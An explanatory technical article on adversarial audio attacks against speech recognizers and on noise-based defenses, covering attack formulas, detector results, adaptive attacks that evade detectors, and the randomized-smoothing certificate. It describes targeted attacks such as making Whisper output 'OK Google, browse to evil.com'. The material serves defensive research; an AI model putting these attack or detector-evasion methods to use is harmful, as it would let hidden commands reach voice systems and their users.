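# Noise flooding and randomized smoothing as defenses for speech recognition

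## How does an attack on a speech recognizer work, and how is its strength measured?

Voice assistants, captioning services and dictation programs use automatic speech recognition software to convert recorded speech into text. Current systems use neural networks, which, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to tiny changes in their input. Someone who can calculate how the output responds to these changes can add a faint sound to a recording that changes the transcript, while a listener still hears the original sentence. Researchers call the added sound an adversarial perturbation.

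Noise flooding and randomized smoothing both defend a recognizer by adding random noise to the recording. Noise flooding adds the noise once, before the recording reaches the recognizer, to mask or reveal the perturbation. Randomized smoothing runs the recognizer on many copies of the recording, each with different random noise, and combines the transcripts by a vote. Under some conditions, the vote comes with a mathematical guarantee.

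*There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) gives the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech. An attacker could get hateful speech past the filter by corrupting its transcript, or get a harmless recording blocked by causing hateful words to appear in its transcript.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Speech systems usually take 16,000 samples a second, so a ten-second sentence becomes 160,000 numbers. Many toolkits scale the samples to lie between −1 and 1, and noise levels such as 0.01 refer to that scale.

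The recognizer first turns the samples into a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy each frequency band carries at each moment. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses 80 bands and computes a new column every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, thought there was no efficient way to compute derivatives through this stage, and attacked a classifier of single spoken commands by trial and error, with a genetic algorithm. In the same year, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, computed derivatives all the way from the transcript back to the individual samples, and made a recognizer output whole sentences of their choice.

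Speech recognizers differ in how they process the spectrogram. DeepSpeech2, which Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues built at Baidu (*Deep Speech 2*, 2015), gives a probability at every time step for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" symbol. Its training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), supplies the rule for turning a sequence of these labels into text, which is to merge repeated labels and then delete the blanks. With ε as the blank, the sequence "a a b ε ε b" becomes "abb". Many label sequences can produce the same sentence, and the probability of the sentence is the sum of their probabilities.

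Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder converts the spectrogram into a series of vectors. The decoder produces the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each one from the audio and the tokens before it. The decoder is therefore also a language model, and a wrong token early in the sentence can affect everything after it.

Both designs are in wide use. In March 2026, the leaderboard maintained by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (*Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2025) listed 26 open models with CTC decoders, 32 with Transformer decoders like Whisper's, and 12 with large language models as decoders. The last two groups are the most accurate, while CTC models are the fastest. NVIDIA's best CTC model was about as accurate as Whisper Large v3 and about 19 times faster, which matters for a defense that has to transcribe every recording many times.

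### How large is a perturbation?

The recognizer receives x + δ, where x is the recording and δ is the perturbation. Two measures of the size of δ are common in this literature. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any sample in δ. The L2 or Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared samples, so it reflects total energy. A single loud click has a large L-infinity norm and a modest L2 norm, while a long quiet hiss has a modest L-infinity norm and a large L2 norm.

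The L2 norm also grows with duration. A steady hiss that lasts four times as long has twice the norm, though it sounds no louder. For this reason Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, state the size of an attack relative to the speech, as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ )

If the perturbation has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech, the ratio is 10, its logarithm is 1 and the SNR is 20 dB. At 40 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the amplitude, so a higher SNR means a quieter attack.

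Experimenters often choose an SNR and convert it into a limit on individual samples. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum SNR of 27 dB, at which the perturbation δ has about 1/500 of the energy of the speech and 1/22 of its amplitude. The paper divides the recording's root-mean-square level by about 22 and lets no sample of δ exceed the result in magnitude, which keeps the SNR of the whole recording from falling below 27 dB.

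Olivier and Raj estimate that a perturbation becomes hard to hear at an SNR of about 20 to 25 dB. Nafez and colleagues describe their 27 dB perturbations as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words, though they relied on computed speech-quality scores, not listeners. SNR averages over the whole recording, so it doesn't capture this difference between speech and silence.

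Carlini and Wagner's older results are also in decibels, but they compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording and are given as negative numbers. Speech has tall, isolated peaks and the attack's perturbations are flatter, so the reported average of −31 dB probably corresponds to an SNR lower than 31 dB.

### How wrong is a transcript?

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). It takes the smallest number of word substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the output from a reference transcript, and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

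WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer outputs "turn on the kitchen". The output has one substitution and one deletion, so the word error rate is two errors in five spoken words, or 40%. Both errors count equally, even though the substitution reverses the command and the deletion is nearly harmless.

WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions is unlimited, while substitutions and deletions together can't exceed the number of words in the reference. If the speaker says "call home" and the recognizer outputs "please call my phone now", there are three insertions and one substitution against two words, so the WER is 200%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports a WER as high as 485.7% under attack. Olivier and Raj capped WER at 100% in their 2021 experiments,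 so high averages from the two papers are not quite comparable.

Formatting can distort the score too. If a system outputs "0" where the reference has "zero", the score counts an error even though the transcription is right, so evaluators usually standardize both texts first. Radford and colleagues report that this step lowered Whisper's WER by up to half on several datasets.

When an attacker wants a particular sentence, it helps to compute a second WER, called the target WER, with that sentence as the reference. A low target WER means that the attack succeeded. In one experiment by Żelasko and colleagues, an undefended DeepSpeech2 under attack had a WER of 102.4% against the words actually spoken and a target WER of 5.1%. A defense that raises the target WER has stopped the attacker's sentence from appearing, but the user may still get gibberish, which can only be detected from the WER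 against the spoken words.

### Three attacks

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, which is harder and usually takes a louder perturbation. The attacks described here are all white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. The model's loss measures how badly its output fits a given transcript, and the gradient shows which way to nudge each of the thousands of audio samples to raise or lower that loss.

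Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual untargeted attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a standard test, on image classifiers. The attacker fixes a limit ε on the L-infinity norm and repeats one step:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( ∇ L(f(x + δ), y) ), −ε, +ε )

Here f is the recognizer, y the correct transcript, L the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the perturbation. Each step moves every sample by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss, then reduces the perturbation wherever it exceeds the limit. If the limit is on the L2 norm, the attacker instead scales down the whole perturbation.

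More steps generally make an attack stronger. Żelasko and colleagues used 7 and call their attack weak, while Olivier and Raj used 50 in 2021 and 200 against Whisper in 2022. Even a long run may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all close together, which suggests that other gradient methods would not find much higher losses. This evidence comes from small image classifiers and is not proof.

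Even a quiet attack can severely degrade transcription. On an undefended DeepSpeech2, Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 8% without an attack, 63% under PGD at 35 dB, 89% at 30 dB and 100% at 25 dB. Whisper is also vulnerable, despite its much larger training set. In the 2022 experiments, PGD at 40 dB raised the largest Whisper model's WER from 1.6% to 34.1%. White noise raised it to a similar level, 32.6%, only when the noise was as loud as the speech, which is a hundred times the amplitude of the attack.

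The Carlini-Wagner attack is targeted, and it looks for the quietest perturbation that works. For a target sentence t it solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(f(x + δ), t), with the peak level of δ at most τ

The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second moves the transcript toward the target, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The attacker starts with a large τ, lowers it and resumes the search each time the recognizer outputs the target, and stops when the search finds no solution.

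Carlini and Wagner tried this on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an earlier CTC model, with 100 recordings and ten target sentences for each. Every attack succeeded, meaning that the output matched the target exactly. Computing one perturbation took about an hour on a single graphics card. Each extra character in the target required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. The method could also make the recognizer transcribe classical music as sentences, or produce no text from speech.

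The attack also works on encoder-decoder models with some adjustment. Olivier and Raj found that the original version had trouble against Whisper because the first token was unusually hard to change, so they gave that token extra weight in the loss. The modified attack then made Whisper transcribe between 53% and 100% of recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", depending on the model. The test set had only 17 recordings, so these figures give only a rough comparison between models.

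Listeners can often hear a Carlini-Wagner perturbation. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) introduces the imperceptible attack, which addresses this with frequency masking, where a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The attack uses the original recording to compute a masking threshold, the level below which an added sound is inaudible, for every frequency and moment. Its first stage finds a small perturbation that produces the target sentence, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. Its second stage removes the limit on peak level and penalizes the perturbation wherever it exceeds the threshold. The attack increases the penalty's weight while the perturbation still produces the target sentence and reduces it when the perturbation fails.

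The attack made Lingvo, an encoder-decoder speech recognizer from Google, output the exact target transcript for all 1,000 recordings. In a listening test with people recruited online, 23% said they heard background noise in clips from the new attack, compared with 66% for Carlini-Wagner and 19% for untouched recordings. Calling the attack "imperceptible" is still a slight overstatement, because listeners who heard the attacked and untouched versions side by side picked the untouched one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

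These perturbations work when the attacker feeds the audio file straight to the recognizer. In simulated rooms with echo, the success rate of both the Carlini-Wagner examples and the basic imperceptible ones fell to zero. Qin and colleagues raised the success rate above 60% by optimizing over many simulated rooms, but every listener noticed the resulting noise.

### Which number to read

PGD fixes the loudness of the noise, so its results are compared by the WER at a given SNR, which a good defense keeps low. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit and can make the noise louder until the recognizer outputs the target sentence. In Olivier and Raj's tests on DeepSpeech2, it raised the WER against the spoken words to 100% for every defense they tried, while the WER against the target sentence never exceeded 13%. Those figures mostly confirm that the attack ran properly. Defenses are compared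 by the SNR at which the attack succeeds, which was 27 dB for the undefended model. A lower SNR is better for the defender because it means the attacker had to add more noise.

The imperceptible attack fits this scheme badly. It changes where the perturbation's energy sits without reducing it, so Olivier and Raj saw no point in reporting a separate SNR for it. Żelasko and colleagues ran the attack for a fixed number of steps, so it could fail, and scored it by target WER.

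These numbers also depend on what the attacker knows about the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defense is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge. Against random noise, this usually means averaging gradients over many draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. A defense that withstands one adaptive attack may still fail against a better one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried to test them this way.

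## Why would random noise disturb an attack more than it disturbs speech?

An attacker chooses the value of every sample in a perturbation to suit one recording and one model. Random noise isn't fitted to the model in this way, and noise flooding depends on this difference. If the defender adds some noise to every recording, the recognizer should still get ordinary speech mostly right, but the noise changes the attacker's chosen values, so they should no longer produce the sentence the attacker wanted.

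In *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) tested random noise against an attack on DeepSpeech, using a sentence from TIMIT, a collection of short recordings by American speakers. DeepSpeech transcribed the untouched recording as "she had her dark suiting greacy wash water all year", with a few mistakes. A Carlini-Wagner perturbation changed the output to "this is an adversarial example". When random noise was added to the perturbed recording, the output became "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer", which no longer contained the attacker's sentence and recovered many of the speaker's words. The same kind of noise on the untouched recording gave "she had yedark sutin greacy wash water all year", so the defense also introduced some errors.

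The noise has to be loud enough to disrupt the attack. Dong and colleagues tested 100 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and measured noise strength in the units of 16-bit audio, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. At strength 10, transcripts of the attacked audio stayed 96% similar to those made before noise was added. At strength 50, which is about 0.0015 on a scale from −1 to 1, that similarity fell to zero, while transcripts of ordinary speech stayed 98% similar. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026), which describes an attack on speech language models, likewise reports that extra noise weakened the attack once the noise was about as large as the attack's perturbation.

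### Why the attack gives way first

Part of the explanation is geometric. A linear classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of w·x + b, where x is the recording and training fixes w and b. The shortest way to change the label is to move x along w until it reaches the boundary between the labels. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, and only about 1/√d of its length points along w, where d is the number of dimensions. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label to have the same effect.

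Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard proved this √d relation in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the noise. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so √d is about 126, or 42 dB. Olivier and Raj found a similar factor for Whisper, where white noise had to have a hundred times the amplitude of a gradient attack to do similar damage. The factor is only a rough guide for speech, though, because the theorem is about single labels and a sentence recognizer has many boundaries.

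The same geometry explains why noise disturbs an attack more. The attacked recording also lies at some distance from the boundary, but on the wrong side. Suppose the attacker stops soon after the label changes, having gone 1% farther than necessary. The margin is then 0.01r, so noise of length 126 × 0.01r, or about 1.3r, is enough to begin undoing the attack. The original recording, at distance r on the correct side, could tolerate noise of 100 times that length. The noise that begins to undo the attack is roughly the size of the perturbation itself, which is consistent with what Dong and colleagues saw.

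An attacker could respond by going further past the boundary. By the same arithmetic, a perturbation that goes 10% past it can withstand ten times as much noise as one that goes 1% past it, but is less than 1 dB louder.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that perturbations can be fragile even without added noise. They kept the audio the same and changed only the number format the recognizer used for arithmetic, which slightly alters how it rounds. The Carlini-Wagner attack made a Whisper model running in 32-bit arithmetic output the exact target sentence for all 100 recordings. When the model transcribed the same files in a 16-bit format, the target WER rose to 79%. On ordinary speech, its WER was 2.03% in both formats. A CTC model was much less sensitive, with a target WER of 6% after the same change.

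The fragility disappears when the attacker optimizes against it. Pizarro and colleagues also ran an attack on CTC models for German that optimized the perturbation for three number formats at once. It succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 1 to 2 dB louder than before. Attacks seem to be sensitive to small changes when their optimization doesn't penalize that sensitivity.

### Measuring how much noise a label survives

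The name "noise flooding" comes from Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*. They worked with a small model that assigns one-second clips to single words such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". Their method measures how much noise it takes to change the model's answer:

1. Run the model on the clip and note the label.
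2. Set the noise limit ε to zero.
3. Raise ε by 50. Draw a random whole number between −ε and ε for every sample, and add these numbers to the original clip.
4. Run the model again. If the label is the same and ε is still below a preset maximum, return to step 3.
5. Return ε, the clip's "flooding score".

A low score means a little noise was enough to change the label. The method finds the threshold that best separates attacked from ordinary clips in a training set, then treats any clip that scores below it as an attack. Smaller noise steps give a more exact score but require more runs of the model.

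Rajaratnam and Kalita suspected that the frequency of the noise would matter, because speech carries most of its information at low frequencies and the perturbations are not limited to any one band. They ran the procedure once with unfiltered noise and four more times with the noise confined to a different quarter of the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz each time.

They generated 20 attack clips for each of the 90 pairs of spoken and target words, using the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. The model still gave the correct word for 128 of the 1,800 clips. They split the remaining 1,672 almost evenly between training and testing, and each set also had 900 ordinary clips.

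In the results, precision is the share of flagged clips that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the method flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Noise | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89.8% | 93.1% | 0.914 |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% | 0.913 |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% | 0.905 |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% | 0.893 |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% | 0.865 |
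| All five scores combined | 91.8% | 93.5% | 0.926 |

The last row shows the best of several methods for combining the scores, a set of decision trees trained with the XGBoost algorithm. This method scores only slightly higher than unfiltered noise, and an earlier detector that combined audio compression with other preprocessing had already reached an F1 of 0.924.

These figures also imply that the combined detector flagged about 8% of the ordinary clips. Half of the test clips were attacks, a much higher share than in normal use. If one clip in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise around 85 false alarms for each attack it caught.

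The method detects attacks but doesn't recover the spoken word, which Rajaratnam and Kalita left to future work. Their test was also easy, because the genetic algorithm doesn't account for the defense and stops as soon as a candidate receives the target label. The finished clip may therefore lie just across the boundary, where a little noise is most likely to change its label. Rajaratnam and Kalita didn't test an adaptive attack, and they warned that attackers had already bypassed combinations of weak defenses for images.

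Dong and colleagues attacked the same kind of single-word model with the same algorithm, but added noise at one fixed strength and used the model's answer for the noisy clip. Gaussian noise with strength 50 cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 12%, while accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 95.0% to 93.2%. At strength 200, the figures were 2% and 90.8%. The success rate measures only how often the model gives the attacker's word, so the model may still have given a wrong word in the other cases.

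### Does the flooding score work on sentences?

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) tested noise flooding on seven sentence recognizers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked recording a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

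Noise flooding averaged 0.90 against both the Carlini-Wagner and the imperceptible attack, and 0.80 against PGD. Its worst result was 0.59, against an untargeted version of the genetic attack, the family of attacks it was invented to detect. The genetic attack changed only 18% to 44% of the words on these recognizers, and Pizarro and colleagues suggest that this made it hard to detect.

In 2026 experiments by Pizarro and colleagues, noise flooding scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on Whisper and between 0.70 and 0.73 on an older recurrent encoder-decoder model. It took 7.36 seconds per recording on a data-center graphics card, because each increase in the noise requires another run of the recognizer. Comparing the transcripts from three number formats took 0.08 seconds and worked better than noise flooding on the CTC and recurrent models, but worse on Whisper.

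### Noise shaped like the masking threshold

The imperceptible attack of Qin and colleagues hides its perturbation under the masking threshold, where listeners can't hear it. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, reasoned that the defender should put the noise in the same place. Their defense adds strong noise where the threshold is high, because the attacker has room for a strong perturbation there, and little noise where the threshold is low.

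The defense splits the recording into short overlapping frames and computes the amplitude of each frequency in each frame, along with the masking threshold θ. For every frame and frequency, it draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 3kθ and standard deviation kθ, where the constant k sets the overall strength of the noise, and adds that number to the amplitude. Because the mean is three standard deviations above zero, nearly every draw is positive, and the defense sets the rare negative ones to zero. At k = 1/6, the noise averages half the threshold and almost always stays below it, in the range where an attacker is most likely to have hidden something.

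Mendes and Hogan varied k and found that recovering the speech takes more noise than stopping the attack. With log k between −6 and −3, the attacker's sentence disappeared, but the recognizer produced no text at all from the attacked recordings. The speaker's words came back only once log k was between −2 and 0. Above that, the noise began to spoil ordinary speech.

They compared the defense, at log k = −1.5, with two simpler ones. MP3 compression discards sounds that people can't hear, and quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of 256.

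| Defense | Target WER under attack | WER on ordinary speech | WER on attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132.44% | 6.41% | 14.58% |
| Quantization | 134.59% | 4.86% | 9.96% |
| Noise shaped by masking | 135.30% | 3.09% | 19.42% |

All three defenses kept the attacker's sentence out of the transcript, and the small differences in the first column hardly matter. The shaped noise caused the fewest errors on ordinary speech, less than half as many as MP3 compression. But it was the worst at recovering the speaker's words after an attack, getting about one word in five wrong, compared with one in ten for quantization. Which defense is better depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm a garbled transcript does.

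Mendes and Hogan argue for noise by considering attackers who know the defense. MP3 compression and quantization always change a recording in the same way, and other researchers had already built attacks that survive them. Random noise is different each time, so an attacker can't know exactly what it will do. An attacker could avoid the noisy regions, but would then have to put the perturbation where people can hear it.

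Neither argument covers an attacker who stays under the masking threshold and optimizes against many random draws of the noise. Mendes and Hogan described this attack, an instance of expectation over transformation, and left it for later work.

### Noise in the mel spectrogram

Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) did run such an attack in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. Their defense, mel domain noise flooding, converts the recording to a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The conversion loses detail, which may remove some of the perturbation. The defense then adds Gaussian noise to the spectrogram, and the neural network melGAN generates new audio from the result. The recognizer receives only this new audio.

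Mehlman and colleagues decided how much noise to add to each frequency band by comparing 100 recordings before and after a PGD attack. The perturbations were strongest in the lower bands, so the defense adds the most noise there.

Generated audio contains audible artifacts, and the standard DeepSpeech2 model did poorly on it even without an attack. So Mehlman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 70% generated and 30% original speech, all with added noise. Their baseline was a simple form of randomized smoothing, which adds white noise at an SNR of 15 dB and averages the character probabilities from five runs.

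The table gives the WER on 500 LibriSpeech recordings. The attacks are untargeted PGD, with limits on the L2 or L-infinity norm of the perturbation.

| Defense | No attack | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.005 | L-infinity, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% | 96.3% | 115.4% |
| Smoothing baseline | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% | 49.2% | 93.3% |
| melGAN without noise | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 104.0% |
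| melGAN with noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 65.6% |

Converting to a spectrogram and back did little by itself. The noise provided most of the protection, lowering the WER from 84.2% to 52.4% under the stronger L2 attack while raising it by about one point on ordinary speech. Against the weaker attacks, the defense was about level with the smoothing baseline. It did better only when the perturbation was large, and the recognizer then still got about half the words wrong or more.

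Results for targeted PGD were similar. At an SNR of 20 dB, the WER was 54.0% with mel domain flooding and 72.9% with the baseline, but at 30 dB the baseline had the lower WER, 24.9% against 29.2%. Mehlman and colleagues also report that the defense withstood the Carlini-Wagner attack. This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the attack's target WER was still 66.7% on the undefended model, which means it mostly failed even without a defense.

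The adaptive attack averaged the gradients from five runs of the defended system at each step, so that the perturbation would work against typical noise. This raised the WER under the stronger L2 attack from 52.4% to 63.3%, undoing about a third of the noise's benefit. Mehlman and colleagues considered the remaining protection fairly strong, but five runs are few, and they give no result for a larger number. They also didn't report an averaged-gradient result for the smoothing baseline, so its 70.6% can't be fairly compared with the 63.3%.

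Results with a second audio generator make it even less clear what the noise does. With waveGAN in place of melGAN, the WER under the same L2 attack was 39.2% without added noise and 40.5% with it. Unlike melGAN, waveGAN takes a random input, so the attacker's gradients change slightly between steps even without added noise. Mehlman and colleagues suggest this may be why the added noise made no difference. If they are right, some of the protection comes from disrupting the attacker's search rather than destroying the perturbation, and an attacker who averages gradients over more random draws should weaken that protection.

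### Noise on the recognizer's output scores

The noise can be added to the model's output instead of the audio. In *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, Park, Ji and Kim (2021) add Gaussian noise to the scores, or logits, that DeepSpeech gives every character at each time step. They then decode the scores again and check how much the text has changed.

Noise disturbs an attack more because the highest-scoring character has a smaller lead in attacked recordings. The gap between the highest and second-highest scores clustered around 4 to 6 in 50 attacked recordings, but was more spread out and often larger, up to about 10, in 50 ordinary ones. Park and colleagues think that in an attacked recording the highest score belongs to the attacker's sentence and the next ones to the original speech, which is still there because the recording has to sound unchanged.

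A small gap is easy to reverse. If both scores receive independent noise with standard deviation s, the difference between them has standard deviation s√2, and the probability that the order of the two scores flips is

P(flip) = Φ( −gap / (s√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 3, the value that Park and colleagues chose, a gap of 5 flips about 12% of the time and a gap of 10 about 1% of the time. Over all the time steps in a sentence, that difference is enough to scramble one transcript and leave the other mostly intact.

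The full method decodes four noisy versions of the scores and compares each resulting text with the original output, character by character. If the average difference is above 60%, it flags the recording as an attack. The neural network needs no retraining and runs only once, which avoids the repeated runs that make the flooding score slow.

The method made no mistakes on 500 ordinary recordings and 500 with Carlini-Wagner perturbations, or on an equally large test with an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Park and colleagues then played recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a phone half a meter away, using perturbations designed to survive being played and re-recorded. The method flagged 3 of 500 ordinary recordings and missed 7 of 500 attacks, while a detector based on low-pass filtering missed 493 of the same attacks.

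Like the flooding score, the method is reliable only for detecting attacks. It sometimes recovered the original words when the perturbation was slight, but not when it was strong. Park and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They expected one to be difficult because the attacker would have to produce the target sentence and widen the gaps at the same time, which would take a lot of computation.

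The closest available test suggests that this is feasible but makes the attack louder. DistriBlock, a detector that Pizarro and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds no noise but measures a related signal, how the recognizer spreads its probability over the possible tokens at each step. Against ordinary targeted attacks, its AUROC was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for noise flooding.

Pizarro and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled this measurement toward its normal value. The attack still produced its target sentences, and the detectors' average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%. But the perturbations became much louder. The SNR, averaged over frames, fell from between 15 and 32 dB to between −12 and 4 dB. Comparing the transcripts before and after filtering caught most of these noisy recordings, though the attackers had not optimized against the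 filter.

### Which frequencies should the noise cover?

The studies that add noise to the sound disagree about which frequencies to add it to. Rajaratnam and Kalita got their best single result from white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise below 2,000 Hz did almost exactly as well, and noise above 6,000 Hz did clearly worse. Mendes and Hogan shape their noise to follow the masking threshold because they assume the attacker does too. Their comparison doesn't include white noise, so it can't show whether the shaping helped.

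Mehlman and colleagues directly compared noise matched to the attack's spectrum with equal noise in every mel band, and which gave the lower WER depended on the attack. Under the stronger L2 attack, the matched noise gave a WER of 52.4% and the equal noise 64.0%. Under the stronger L-infinity attack, the difference was reversed and much larger, with 65.6% for the matched noise and 25.8% for the equal noise.

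The reversal probably occurred because the attack's spectrum was measured on L2 perturbations. An L-infinity limit lets the attacker change every sample by the same maximum amount, so the perturbation's energy is probably spread more evenly across frequencies, and noise concentrated in the low bands doesn't cover much of it.

The attacker chooses the perturbation after the defender has chosen the noise, and can move its energy to frequencies where shaped noise is weak. White noise doesn't require the defender to guess the attacker's spectrum. White Gaussian noise added directly to the samples is also the kind for which randomized smoothing can offer a guarantee.

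## What does randomized smoothing prove for a single label, and how quiet an attack does it cover?

Take a classifier f that assigns a recording one label from a fixed list, such as "yes", "no" or "stop". Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier g from it, which returns the label that f gives most often when the recording is mixed with fresh Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c ), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

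Each sample of the noise ε is an independent draw with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation has to be before it can change the output of g. Suppose that f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and that p is greater than 1/2. Then g(x + δ) = A for every perturbation δ with

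‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ. For example, 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The length R, called the certified radius, is 1.28σ when p is 0.9, 2.33σ when p is 0.99 and 3.09σ when p is 0.999.

This version of the theorem allows for a single rival label getting all the remaining probability. If the most common rival is known to have probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large.

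The theorem holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues report that earlier methods for checking a network exactly had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. They applied smoothing to full-size photographs. Others had already proved guarantees for smoothing, but with smaller radii.

### Why a small perturbation can't change the vote

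The proof compares two Gaussian distributions of noisy recordings, one centered on the original recording x and the other on the attacked recording x + δ. Both have standard deviation σ, so they overlap almost completely when the length of δ is small compared with σ.

The proof uses only the fact that f gives label A to at least a share p of the first cloud. From this it derives the smallest share of the second cloud that f could label A. If that share is still above one half, A wins the vote on the attacked recording too.

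The worst f would assign A to a set of points that holds a share p of the first cloud and as little of the second as possible. We can build this set by starting with the points where the second cloud is thinnest relative to the first and adding points in that order until the set reaches the share p. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to decide which of two distributions a sample came from, shows that no other set with the same share of the first cloud holds less of the second.

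For two Gaussians with the same spread, the ratio of their densities at a point depends only on the point's position along δ. The set is therefore a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The problem now has just one dimension:

1. Measure position along δ, with the original recording at 0 and the attacked one at ‖δ‖.
2. The half-space holds a share p of the first cloud, so its boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(p).
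3. Seen from the center of the second cloud, the boundary is at σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖.
4. The half-space therefore holds a share Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ) of the second cloud.
5. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, with p = 0.9 and a perturbation of length 0.5σ, the unfavorable classifier still gives label A to Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or about 78%, of the noisy copies. At a length of 1.28σ, the share falls to 50%, so the guarantee ends.

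Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be improved without knowing more about f, because the half-space classifier fits all the measurements, and its vote changes just beyond R. The certified radius is a lower limit on robustness, so an attack outside it may or may not succeed, and a real network may be much more robust than the radius indicates. They constructed a one-dimensional example in which no perturbation of any size changes the vote, although the theorem certifies only a radius close to zero.

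### From the theorem to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification algorithm estimates it by sampling. It works as follows:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common label A.
2. Run f on a larger number n of new noisy copies and count how many get label A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
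4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The algorithm chooses the label from one set of copies and estimates p from another, because a label chosen for its high count in the first set would tend to have an inflated count there. The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is calculated from the binomial distribution of the count. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies get label A and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.943 and the radius is about 1.58σ.

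The failure rate α applies to each recording separately. With α at 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the algorithm returns a radius within which the vote can change. This chance of error comes from sampling, since the theorem itself has no failure rate.

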